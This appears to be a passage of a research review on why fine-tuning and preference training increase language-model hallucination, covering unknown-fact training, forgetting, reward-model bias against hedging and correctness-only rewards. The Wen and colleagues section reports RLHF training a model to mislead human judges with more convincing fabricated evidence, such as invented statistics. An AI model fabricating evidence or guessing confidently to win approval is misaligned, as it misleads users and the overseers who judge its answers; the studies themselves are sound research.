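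test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

By this formula, a model scores about 44% after learning a training set of known facts and about 29% after learning a set of Unknown facts. Accuracy also fell on facts the model had known well. After training only on Unknown facts, the model answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the best stopping point, but 55.8% after 50 epochs.

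This partly answers the objection about updating all the weights, because the model did learn the new facts and the harm came as it learned them.

Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that were absent from training, by up to 6 percentage points, compared with 14 on the kinds that were included. For example, learning where one entity is located could make the model worse at recalling who founded another. Gekhman and colleagues inferred that the model had probably learned a general behaviour of giving answers that were not based on its knowledge.

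However, they measured the loss of facts the model had known. They count a hallucination when a model fails a question it could answer before fine-tuning, whether it has forgotten the fact or still stores it but fails to produce it. The choice of training data made little difference on facts the model had never known. At the best stopping point, a model trained only on HighlyKnown facts and one trained only on Unknown facts each answered 0.6% of Unknown test questions correctly.

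Neither of these training sets contained an example of abstaining, so even demonstrations that perfectly matched the model's knowledge did not train it to decline a question. Gekhman and colleagues counted abstentions in a separate comparison. A model trained on an equal mix of known and Unknown facts answered every test question. When they changed the Unknown answers in that mix to "I don't know", the model answered 59% of the questions. Their figures imply that wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, and correct answers from 43% to 36%.

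Removing demonstrations that go beyond a model's knowledge therefore protects what it knows but doesn't teach it to abstain. A model trained only on the best-known facts (HighlyKnown) also scored lower overall than one trained on less well-known facts (MaybeKnown), 40.5% against 43.6%, mainly because it was worse at recalling other facts that it half knew.

### Blind guesses on unfamiliar questions

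*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) examines fine-tuning on facts the model never knew. They argue that on a familiar example, the model can lower its training loss by connecting the question to what it already knows. On an unfamiliar one it has no such connection, but it can still lower its average loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. They call such an answer a "blind guess" because it doesn't depend on the particular question, and they predicted that a model would give one whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

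In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on different sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the familiar questions had the same even spread, but the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards giving each letter a 25% probability, and the second moved towards 50% for B and 50% for C.

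The researchers then fine-tuned three models on trivia questions. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it increasingly abstained on unfamiliar test questions. The third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned to questions at random, and its abstentions did not correspond to what it knew. Gao's argument predicts this result when what the demonstrators don't know is unrelated to what the model doesn't know.

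The same pattern appeared in reinforcement learning, which Schulman hoped would teach models the limits of their knowledge. When a correct answer earned a reward of 2 and a wrong one earned −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions if abstaining also earned −3, and abstained if abstaining earned 0.

The problem also affects reward models. One whose unfamiliar training examples were all correct answers gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, true or false. To avoid this, Kang and colleagues trained a reward model on answers sampled from its own base model, which are mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects. They then used it to train a model to write biographies and plot summaries. In the biographies, 64% of the claims were true, compared with 47% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. In the summaries, 80% were true, compared with 45%. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, the model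 with SFT alone invented a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the reward model wrote only that it was a series of short films with puppets.

These experiments nearly test whether training on answers the model does not know adds fabrication, because the trivia models differed only in the answers attached to their training questions. They show that the answers paired with unfamiliar questions in training control what a model does when it lacks knowledge. But the alternative to a correct answer was always "I don't know". Kang and colleagues did not train a trivia model on familiar questions alone, and such a model might fabricate just as often as one also trained on correct answers to unfamiliar questions.

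### How the damage spreads

In most experiments of this kind, researchers have to estimate what the model knew before fine-tuning. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled this directly in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, field of study and university. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them in an extra round of pretraining, then used half of those 2,000 as known facts for fine-tuning and kept the other half for testing. The model had never encountered the remaining 1,000 people.

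A baseline model fine-tuned only on known people gave the right university for 44.2% of the test people. When the researchers substituted unknown people in only the university training questions, this fell to 17.9%. Making the same change to any of the other three kinds of question also reduced accuracy on that kind by more than half. Accuracy on the three unchanged kinds fell only slightly.

The loss was already about as large after a single epoch, which seems to conflict with the finding that Unknown facts do little harm if training stops early. This may be because the model had learned about these people from brief training on synthetic biographies and knew them less firmly than facts from ordinary pretraining. With real facts, accuracy fell by a smaller but still large 37%. Replacing part of the known data for one kind of question did much less harm if the researchers kept the rest of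 the known data in training than if they removed it.

Dang and colleagues also studied attention, the mechanism a network uses to draw on earlier words when it produces the next one. After fine-tuning on people it did not know, the model attended less to the person's name as it began its answer. When the researchers added a penalty that kept the attention layers' output close to its original state, accuracy on the affected questions fell much less, which suggests that the shift in attention is part of the cause. Using known facts as the last 20% of the training data also limited the drop, and accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts.

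On questions that required some reasoning, accuracy fell more when the wording was similar to the training questions than when only the meaning was the same. Training the model on a set of questions about people it did not know lowered its accuracy on the same questions about people it did know by about 26%. Accuracy fell by 17% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether a birth year is even instead of odd, and by only 7% on questions with the same meaning in different words.

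A model that relies on the wording of a question and neglects the person's name will produce a plausible university for anyone. The answer looks much like a blind guess, even though the model had learned the right one.

### Forgetting and how to prevent it

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, treat the loss of known facts as forgetting. They borrow remedies from continual learning, a field in which researchers have long studied how training a model on new things disturbs what it already knows.

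Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy on the test facts rose to 93% in the first one or two epochs, as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the Unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall this way when they left out the Unknown facts. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, ended at about 85% when trained on both kinds of facts and at least 95% when trained on known facts alone.

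One remedy is parameter freezing, in which developers update some of the weights and hold the rest fixed. Language models alternate between attention layers and feed-forward layers. The feed-forward layers process each word's representation separately, and earlier researchers had linked them to storing facts. Updating only the attention layers let the model learn the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it forgot very little of what it already knew.

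For cases where developers want the model to learn the new facts, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch and saved a frozen copy, the teacher. They then continued training on the full mixture with an extra term in the loss:

loss = next-word loss + λ × divergence from the teacher

The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for each next token have moved from the teacher's, and λ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how heavily this is penalized. The model can still raise the probability of a new answer, but it is penalized for changing its other predictions.

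| What they trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on known test facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, known facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |
| All weights, standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Self-distillation reduced the accuracy loss from about 15 points to about 2, while the model learned nearly as many new facts. Methods that directly limit changes to the weights worked much less well, with final accuracies between 80% and 84%. The important part of the teacher's output seems to be its most probable tokens. Matching only the top 76 at each position worked about as well as matching all tokens, while matching 76 random ones did nothing. Freezing parameters may be less reliable, since Kaplan and colleagues report that in larger models they had to restrict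 training to a single component of the attention layers.

They also fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca's training data, which is closer to what developers do, and the harm was much smaller. With standard SFT, accuracy on known facts rose from 82% to 87% over three epochs, then fell to just under 80% after five. That was 7.4 points below the peak but only 2.6 points below the starting level, a difference of about six of the 229 test questions. With self-distillation, the model ended about 3 points above its starting level. These results suggest that ordinary instruction data can improve a model's recall before doing any damage, and that the 15-point loss reflects a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model.

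### Three explanations for forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues compared three possible causes. The first is behaviour cloning, for which they cite Schulman, where the model learns to answer regardless of what it knows. The second is that the model has limited capacity for facts, so new ones push out old ones. The third is interference, where learning a fact about one thing disturbs stored facts about similar things.

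To tell these apart, they invented many places and taught the model which country each one is in. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points, however many new facts the model learned.

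This is good evidence against the capacity explanation, because a million facts about random identifiers should fill a model's memory as fast as a million facts about towns. The form of the answers hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced the countries with random labels, name-like places still caused a loss of 41 points, while identifiers caused a loss of 4.

They also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of an invented name with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

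| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Invented name, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Invented name, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Invented name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The representations of real places also changed, moving by about 5% in every run while the model learned the question format. With name-like places, the movement continued to about 11%, but with identifiers or self-distillation it stayed near 5%.

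Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Each subject has a key, which is the vector (list of numbers) that represents it in the network, and the memory links each key to an answer. Learning a new fact j changes the score of any answer y for an old subject h by

change in score = η × (similarity between y and the new answer, relative to the model's current prediction) × ρ

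where η is the learning rate and ρ is the overlap between the two subjects' keys. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two keys overlap. If the score of "Greece" overtakes that of "Italy", the model has forgotten where Milan is.

Over M new facts, these disturbances typically add up to about η√(S/d), where d is the length of the keys and S is M times the average squared overlap. Forgetting becomes likely when this total is large compared with the lead the right answer had before fine-tuning. This explains why self-distillation helps, since self-distillation limits changes in the scores themselves. It also fits the finding that accuracy drops more on half-known facts, which presumably have a smaller lead. Accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% to 43%.

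The account correctly predicts the order of the four kinds of name but does less well when the number of facts varies. If the similarities in the table are used as ρ, S is at least 200,000 for a million identifiers (0.45² × 1,000,000) and at most 10,000 for 10,000 invented names. The identifiers should then have caused more forgetting, but they caused at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the invented names. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, and the similarity they measured may not be the kind of overlap that matters for forgetting.

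### Whether interference refutes the imitation argument

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference is a main cause of hallucinations from fine-tuning, and that behaviour cloning doesn't fit their results. They reason that if models learned to answer whether or not they knew the answer, unknown facts should do the same harm whatever the names look like.

The result does count against one version of the imitation argument, Gekhman and colleagues' suggestion that models lose known facts because they learn to produce ungrounded answers. A model can evidently learn a million answers with no basis in its earlier knowledge and still recall almost everything it knew about real places.

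Schulman's argument, however, was about questions whose answers the model never knew. In the experiments that compare the three explanations, Kaplan and colleagues tested models only on questions the models could reliably answer before fine-tuning, where answering is the right behaviour. A model that had learned to answer every question would lose no accuracy on such a test, so the habit Schulman described could have gone undetected in every run, including the one with known facts alone.

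Testing the models on real places they had never known would be an improvement, but it might still miss a habit of fabricating answers learned from identifiers. A string like "Loc_fcfb46ee" does not look like a place name, and the training data also included known facts about real places, so the model could have learned to treat identifiers and names differently. Kang and colleagues found that behaviour carries over from unfamiliar training questions to unfamiliar test questions, but their questions all came from the same source and looked alike.

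Gekhman and colleagues had avoided invented facts because most new facts in real training data, such as the birthplace of someone whose name the model knows, concern subjects it has already encountered. The lack of harm from random identifiers is therefore weak evidence of what a model learns from demonstrations about real people it knows only slightly.

The gradual increase in harm is ambiguous for the same reason. The more an invented name resembles real ones, the more the training should affect real names, whether it damages stored facts or teaches a habit of guessing. The wrong answers could help separate these explanations. If the model is guessing blindly, its errors should follow the overall mix of countries in the training data. If the training interferes with stored facts, the model's answers for Milan should shift towards the countries of the invented places whose keys are closest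 to Milan's.

The movement of the representations is better evidence for interference, because a habit of guessing would not require the model's representation of Milan to change. But similar names don't seem to explain all of the damage. Dang and colleagues used names of the same kind throughout and found that the damage depended heavily on the wording of the question, which Kaplan and colleagues kept constant.

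The distinction also matters for remedies such as self-distillation, in which the teacher has learned only from questions with answers. Keeping the model close to the teacher preserves known facts, but it also preserves how the teacher responds when it doesn't know the answer.

A direct test of Schulman's claim would compare two models trained on the same known facts and the same examples of abstaining on questions they could not answer. One would also be trained on correct answers to other questions beyond its knowledge. Researchers would then ask both models about real people and places that neither knew, and count fabrications and abstentions. If the two models fabricated equally often, the lack of abstentions in the demonstrations would better explain fabrication after ordinary SFT than training on unknown answers would.

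## Preference training that marks down uncertainty

After SFT, a model that cannot answer a question will sometimes guess confidently, sometimes hedge its guess and sometimes abstain. Preference training shifts this mix toward the responses raters prefer. Even if raters choose a confident wrong answer over an admission of doubt only slightly more than half the time, the optimization can amplify that preference until the model usually guesses confidently.

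### From a rater's choice to a model's behaviour

The reward model gives each response a single score r, and developers fit it so that the difference between two scores predicts which response raters choose. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(raters choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its weights until the choices in the data are as probable as possible under this formula. The score doesn't record why raters made a choice, so a response that lost because it was false and one that lost because it sounded unsure can end up with the same score.

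Developers then train the language model to maximise

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

This is the same kind of penalty as in self-distillation, with the model after SFT in place of the teacher and β as the weight. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. The best possible solution has an exact form:

new probability of a response = starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

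Dividing by Z, the sum of the numerators over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. DPO, which skips the separate reward model, aims at the same solution. It rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the ratio of a response's new probability to its starting probability, then fits that expression directly to the raters' choices.

Suppose a model abstains 30% of the time on a question it can't answer and makes up an answer the other 70%. Abstentions score one point lower than made-up answers, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the weight of abstaining by exp(−1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.135. The weights are then 0.3 × 0.135 = 0.041 for abstaining and 0.7 for answering, so the probability of abstaining falls from 30% to about 5% (0.041 ÷ 0.741).

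A one-point gap means that raters choose the made-up answer 73% of the time and abstention 27% of the time, but the trained model abstains far less than 27% of the time. The effect is stronger at a lower β. With a β of 0.1, a rater preference of only 55% to 45% for the made-up answer is enough to reduce abstention from 30% to 5%.

Real training only approximates this solution, since developers stop after a limited number of steps. Under the formula, preference training also can't introduce a response whose starting probability is zero. Gekhman and colleagues' fine-tuned model answered every test question because its training data contained no abstentions, so preference training that rewarded abstaining would have had almost no abstentions to reinforce.

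The size of the gap depends on whether raters notice that the made-up answer is false. Raters who notice may well prefer an abstention, but the others are comparing what looks like a good answer with no answer.

### What raters choose

Linguists call phrases such as "I think" and "perhaps" weakeners, and phrases such as "I'm certain" strengtheners. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted both in four preference datasets used to train an open reward model. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the chosen responses and 5.02% of the rejected ones. When a response with weakeners was paired with a plain one, it was chosen 9% less often. Strengtheners brought no advantage and were also slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95% against 2.72%).

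Raters therefore seem to mark down doubt without rewarding extra certainty. They may still favor answers that sound confident, because people treat a plain statement as a confident one. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of a chatbot's replies to hard questions about capital cities, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed extra certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

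The bias in the datasets is small, and it may have arisen because responses with weakeners were worse, rather than because of the wording itself. A writer or model that hedges is often less likely to be right.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, dealt with part of this problem by varying the tone themselves. They instructed several models to write either authoritatively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and did not show the raters these instructions. One group of raters scored the overall quality of the responses and another marked errors. The researchers also checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates.

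Raters missed more factual errors in the assertive responses and fewer in the cautious ones. They judged the cautious responses to contain more factual errors than responses written without any instruction about tone, but the researchers' own check found fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. Across all the responses, assertiveness correlated with the quality score at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the influence could run either way, because good responses may also seem more assertive.

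Confident wording therefore seems to raise the score directly, and it also hides some of the errors that would otherwise lower it.

### How reward models score a hedge

Zhou and colleagues also tested the reward model that developers had trained on the four datasets. They gave it short replies to questions about capital cities, using 30 phrasings common in chatbot output. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones 0.82 and weakened ones −1.86. The order of plain and strengthened replies matches the raters' choices, but the gaps are much larger than the human data suggest. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain and weakened replies corresponds to raters choosing the plain one more than 99% of the time. The comparison with the human data is rough because the test replies differed mainly in wording, while responses in the datasets differed in many other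 ways.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) say that a good reward model should rank four responses to a question it can judge in this order, from best to worst: a direct correct answer, a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. They tested five reward models on questions covering general knowledge, academic subjects and school mathematics. Every hedged answer used the phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

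In 19 of 20 combinations of reward model and test set, the model usually scored the direct wrong answer above the hedged wrong one. The exception was a model from the Allen Institute for AI on the PlausibleQA test set, where it favoured the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time. The reward models also often scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one. Hedging the correct answer reduced their accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The paper's figures imply that Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models, picked the correct answer about 73% of the time when both answers were direct, but only about 46% of the time, which is below chance, when the correct one was hedged.

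One of the five was the older reward model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. It lost the least accuracy, 9.4 points, but it had less to lose because it was right only about half the time even without hedges. The four newer models lost between 22.6 and 30.6 points, so developers have not removed this bias as reward models have improved.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found the same bias when confidence was stated as a number. They made two copies of a response and added a confidence score between 7 and 10 to one and between 0 and 3 to the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even for responses that had lost the original comparison, where lower confidence would have been more appropriate.

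### What changes in the trained model

Zhou and colleagues prompted three GPT-3 family models, one from each stage of training, to express their certainty. The base model and the fine-tuned model expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, whereas the RLHF model expressed certainty more often. Llama 2 models showed the same reversal between the base and chat versions. Across nine deployed models, 47% of the answers that contained an expression of certainty were wrong. The comparisons between versions are consistent with a biased reward, but they can't isolate its effect because the public versions differed in more than the reward.

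Leng and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with versions that had also gone through preference training. They asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 after answering. On a common-sense test, the preference-trained models mostly gave scores near the top, while the fine-tuned models' scores were more spread out.

They also report that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, made calibration worse, but their detailed results are more mixed. Across six test sets, each run with and without step-by-step reasoning, PPO lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama3-8B in nine of 12 comparisons. For Mistral-7B, the changes were small, and more of them were increases.

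Changes in accuracy explain most of the apparent conflict. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On school mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning, PPO raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 55% to 74% and lowered its ECE from 0.44 to 0.26. Its average stated confidence was therefore about 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after. By the same calculation, confidence rose in all 12 comparisons, but by no more than 2.3 percentage points. Most of the stated overconfidence was already there after SFT, and ECE often fell because the model was right more often.

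In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how the trained model's answers affect the people who judge them. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to answer two-option questions about long passages and to argue for its answers. They then applied RLHF with one of two reward models, a specialised one trained on human judgements of such arguments and a general one trained on ordinary chatbot comparisons. People had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. They could read the passage and earned a bonus for correct judgements.

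RLHF barely changed how often the model was right, but it raised the share of answers people accepted. With the specialised reward model, the acceptance rate on questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With the general reward model, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In a similar experiment with computer programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

The model made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before and more convincing afterwards. In one case the model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented statistics about the benefits to national economies, and the person judging the answer cited those statistics as a reason to agree. RLHF doesn't seem to have introduced the fabrication here, though Wen and colleagues did not count how often it occurred. When they instead rewarded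 the model for actual correctness, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that flaws in the original reward were responsible.

The experiment is less informative about knowledge, because the passage contained the evidence needed to answer. The model also had to choose one of the two options, so the results can't show whether RLHF would have made it abstain less.

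### Repairing the reward

Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. In one, PPO-M, they trained the reward model further on copies of responses with different confidence scores. They trained it to score the high-confidence copy higher when raters had chosen the response, and the low-confidence copy higher when raters had rejected it.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how developers use its score. They remove the stated confidence from the response, score what remains, and adjust the result:

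adjusted reward = reward + 2 × (reward − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

If an answer scores one point above the running average and the model states a confidence of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model gains 0.8 points. If the answer scores one point below the average, the model loses 0.8 points at a confidence of 0.9 and gains 0.8 at 0.1. Neither fix requires developers to know the correct answers. Both assume that higher-scoring answers are more likely to be correct, which the evidence on raters gives some reason to doubt.

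The table shows ECE for Llama3-8B answering without step-by-step reasoning. The third column of figures is a control that used the same requests for confidence as PPO-M but kept the original reward model.

| Test | SFT | PPO | PPO with confidence requests | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| School science | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
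| TruthfulQA | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| School mathematics | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Counting objects | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The control is the best evidence in the study that a biased reward model changes the model trained on it. On TruthfulQA, average stated confidence, calculated by adding accuracy to ECE, was about 99% with the original reward model and 87% with the repaired one. Both runs used the same requests for confidence. In ordinary PPO the prompts didn't ask for confidence, so the model gave few confidence scores for the reward model's bias towards high numbers to affect. This may be why stated confidence rose so little in ordinary PPO.

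The repairs seem to have taught the model to state lower confidence more than to recognise its errors. In these tests, AUROC for PPO-M and PPO-C stayed between 0.48 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. A version of the repair for DPO did better, raising Mistral-7B's AUROC from 0.58 to 0.72 on school science questions. It also lowered the ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.29 to 0.10. None of these repairs reduced general ability much. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Llama3-8B scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C.

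Fein and colleagues removed the bias from inside the reward model, without retraining it. A reward model turns each response into a vector of numbers and calculates the score from that vector. They averaged the vectors for hedged answers, did the same for those answers without the hedge, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. Before scoring each new response, they subtracted the part of its vector that lay along this direction. The table gives averages over four test sets.

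| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged, before → after (points) | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 | 34% → 46% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 5% → 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 13% → 64% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 26% → 70% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 5% → 60% |

After the repair, a reward model still usually preferred the correct answer without a hedge when it could tell that answer from a wrong one, but when it couldn't, it preferred the hedged version more often than not, averaged over the test sets. The vectors apparently contain information about how reliable the reward model's own judgement is, which the bias against hedging had hidden. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, remained at 70.1%.

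The method was less reliable for stated confidence. Removing the corresponding directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B. In Skywork-Llama-8B it reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, although removing only half of each component did no harm. Fein and colleagues did not train any language models with the repaired rewards, so they don't know whether such models would hedge when they should.

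### Penalties on hedges and penalties on abstention

Most of this evidence concerns hedges, yet researchers often cite it as if it also covered abstention. The two penalties have different effects on the number of false answers. Suppose that, on a question it can't answer, a model gives a plain wrong answer 40% of the time, a hedged wrong answer 30% of the time, and abstains 30% of the time. With a β of 0.5, the optimum formula gives these results:

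| Response that scores one point lower | Plain wrong answer | Hedged wrong answer | Abstention | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Hedged answer | 54% | 5% | 41% | 59% |
| Abstention | 54% | 41% | 5% | 95% |
| Both | 83% | 8% | 8% | 92% |

Penalizing only hedges makes the remaining wrong answers sound more confident but reduces their number, because some of the probability moves to abstaining. Penalizing abstention makes almost every response a wrong answer. Fabrication therefore rises under this formula only if training penalizes abstention, and the studies of hedges don't show that it does.

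Zhou and colleagues and Fein and colleagues measured hedging phrases, while Leng and colleagues measured stated confidence scores. Only Hosking and colleagues measured a penalty for declining to answer. In one of their experiments, one group of raters scored 900 responses for quality and another marked ten types of error in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other error, and much more than factual errors did. But the tasks were summarising news articles, describing products and explaining how to do things, which the models could generally attempt, so a refusal was usually a failure to help. Raters may be more forgiving of "I don't know" when the model can't answer the question.

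The strong claim, that raters penalise models for saying "I don't know", is therefore plausible but poorly supported. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) makes this claim central to a philosophical argument that RLHF produces systems indifferent to the truth, but offers no measurements of the penalty. The one-point gap in the worked example is also an assumption, since none of these studies measured how an honest "I don't know" scores against a fabricated answer.

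The penalties for sounding uncertain and for abstaining may be hard to separate in practice. When Hosking and colleagues told models to sound uncertain, the share of responses that refused the task rose from 3.5% to 24%. Training that discourages models from sounding uncertain could therefore also discourage them from abstaining. Conversely, developers can increase abstention by adding preference pairs in which the abstaining response is preferred.

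### Vague answers and the InstructGPT results

A reward model that favours direct answers may still favour vague ones. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote responses to make many general claims instead of a few precise ones. In their example, a sentence explaining how exercise reduces a particular kind of fat becomes a statement that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being". The four reward models they tested, and three commercial chatbots acting as judges, favoured the vague versions more often than people did. The reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters about vagueness in more than half of cases.

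This is evidence against the simple view that preference training always pushes models towards definite claims. A vague answer contains fewer specific claims that could be false, so a model that became vague when it lacked knowledge would fabricate less. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague claims less because they are harder to prove wrong. But vague answers don't tell the reader that the model is unsure, and they can sound just as confident as precise ones. The same reward model could penalise "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1912" and reward a paragraph that never gives a date.

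The study also supports the idea that reward models exaggerate patterns in human choices. Across five features, including length and technical jargon, the average correlation with preference was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. After further training on pairs in which the vague response loses, the disagreement over vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points.

The other major piece of contrary evidence is OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT. It includes results on tasks such as summarising, where a response should contain only information from the supplied text. GPT-3, the base model, made up information in 41% of cases, while InstructGPT, which had gone through both SFT and RLHF, did so in 21%. But a chart in the paper shows that models with SFT alone made up information less often than the RLHF models. People have therefore cited the paper both as evidence that alignment training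 reduces fabrication, relative to the base model, and as evidence that RLHF increases it, relative to SFT alone.

The figures are consistent with both conclusions. SFT may have removed many invented details, and RLHF may then have put some back. The results apply only indirectly to fabrication from lack of knowledge, though, because the prompt contained everything the model needed to write the summary.

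The paper also shows that preference training doesn't have to penalize uncertainty. OpenAI told its raters to reward epistemic humility, and suspected this was partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much on simple questions. On TruthfulQA, when models were instructed to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, the RLHF models tended to give truthful but uninformative replies, while GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood.

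## Rewards and benchmarks that count only correct answers

Preference training rewards guessing only if raters, or the reward model fitted to their choices, rank a made-up answer above an admission of ignorance. Better-informed raters would weaken that incentive to guess. A correctness-only reward creates the incentive even when the grader catches every false answer, because a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention.

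### The confidence threshold

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores r and a wrong answer scores −L, where r is less than 1 and L is zero or more. If the model's best answer has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L

Answering therefore beats abstaining when p(1 + L) − L is greater than r, or

p > (r + L) / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. The table shows the threshold under five scoring rules and what a model should do under each if its best answer has a 30% chance of being right.

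| Score for abstaining (r) | Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Threshold | Average score for answering at 30% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.30 | Answer |
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% | 0.125 | Answer |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | −0.40 | Abstain |
| 0 | 3 | 75% | −1.80 | Abstain |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.30 | Abstain |

A one-point penalty for a wrong answer and a half-point reward for abstaining give the same confidence threshold for answering. Kalai and colleagues note that, in general, a penalty of L has the same effect on strategy as a reward of L/(1 + L) for abstaining. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) credits the rule to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970.

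When r and L are both zero, the threshold is zero, so any guess with a chance of being right beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that such a guess always exists, whatever the model believes about the answer. They assume a finite number of plausible responses and a grader that marks at least one of them correct and never gives credit for abstaining. The responses' chances of being correct must then add up to at least one, so at least one response has a chance above zero. A guess at a stranger's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, while abstaining earns zero.

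If the grader checks only the date, "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1912" gets the same reward as "It was 1912". A correctness-only reward can explain why a model answers when it doesn't know, but the confident wording has to come from somewhere else, such as the demonstrations or preference training.

### How reinforcement learning removes abstentions

The formula gives the best strategy, but training may not find it. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for tasks with checkable answers, the model writes several responses to the same question. Training then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

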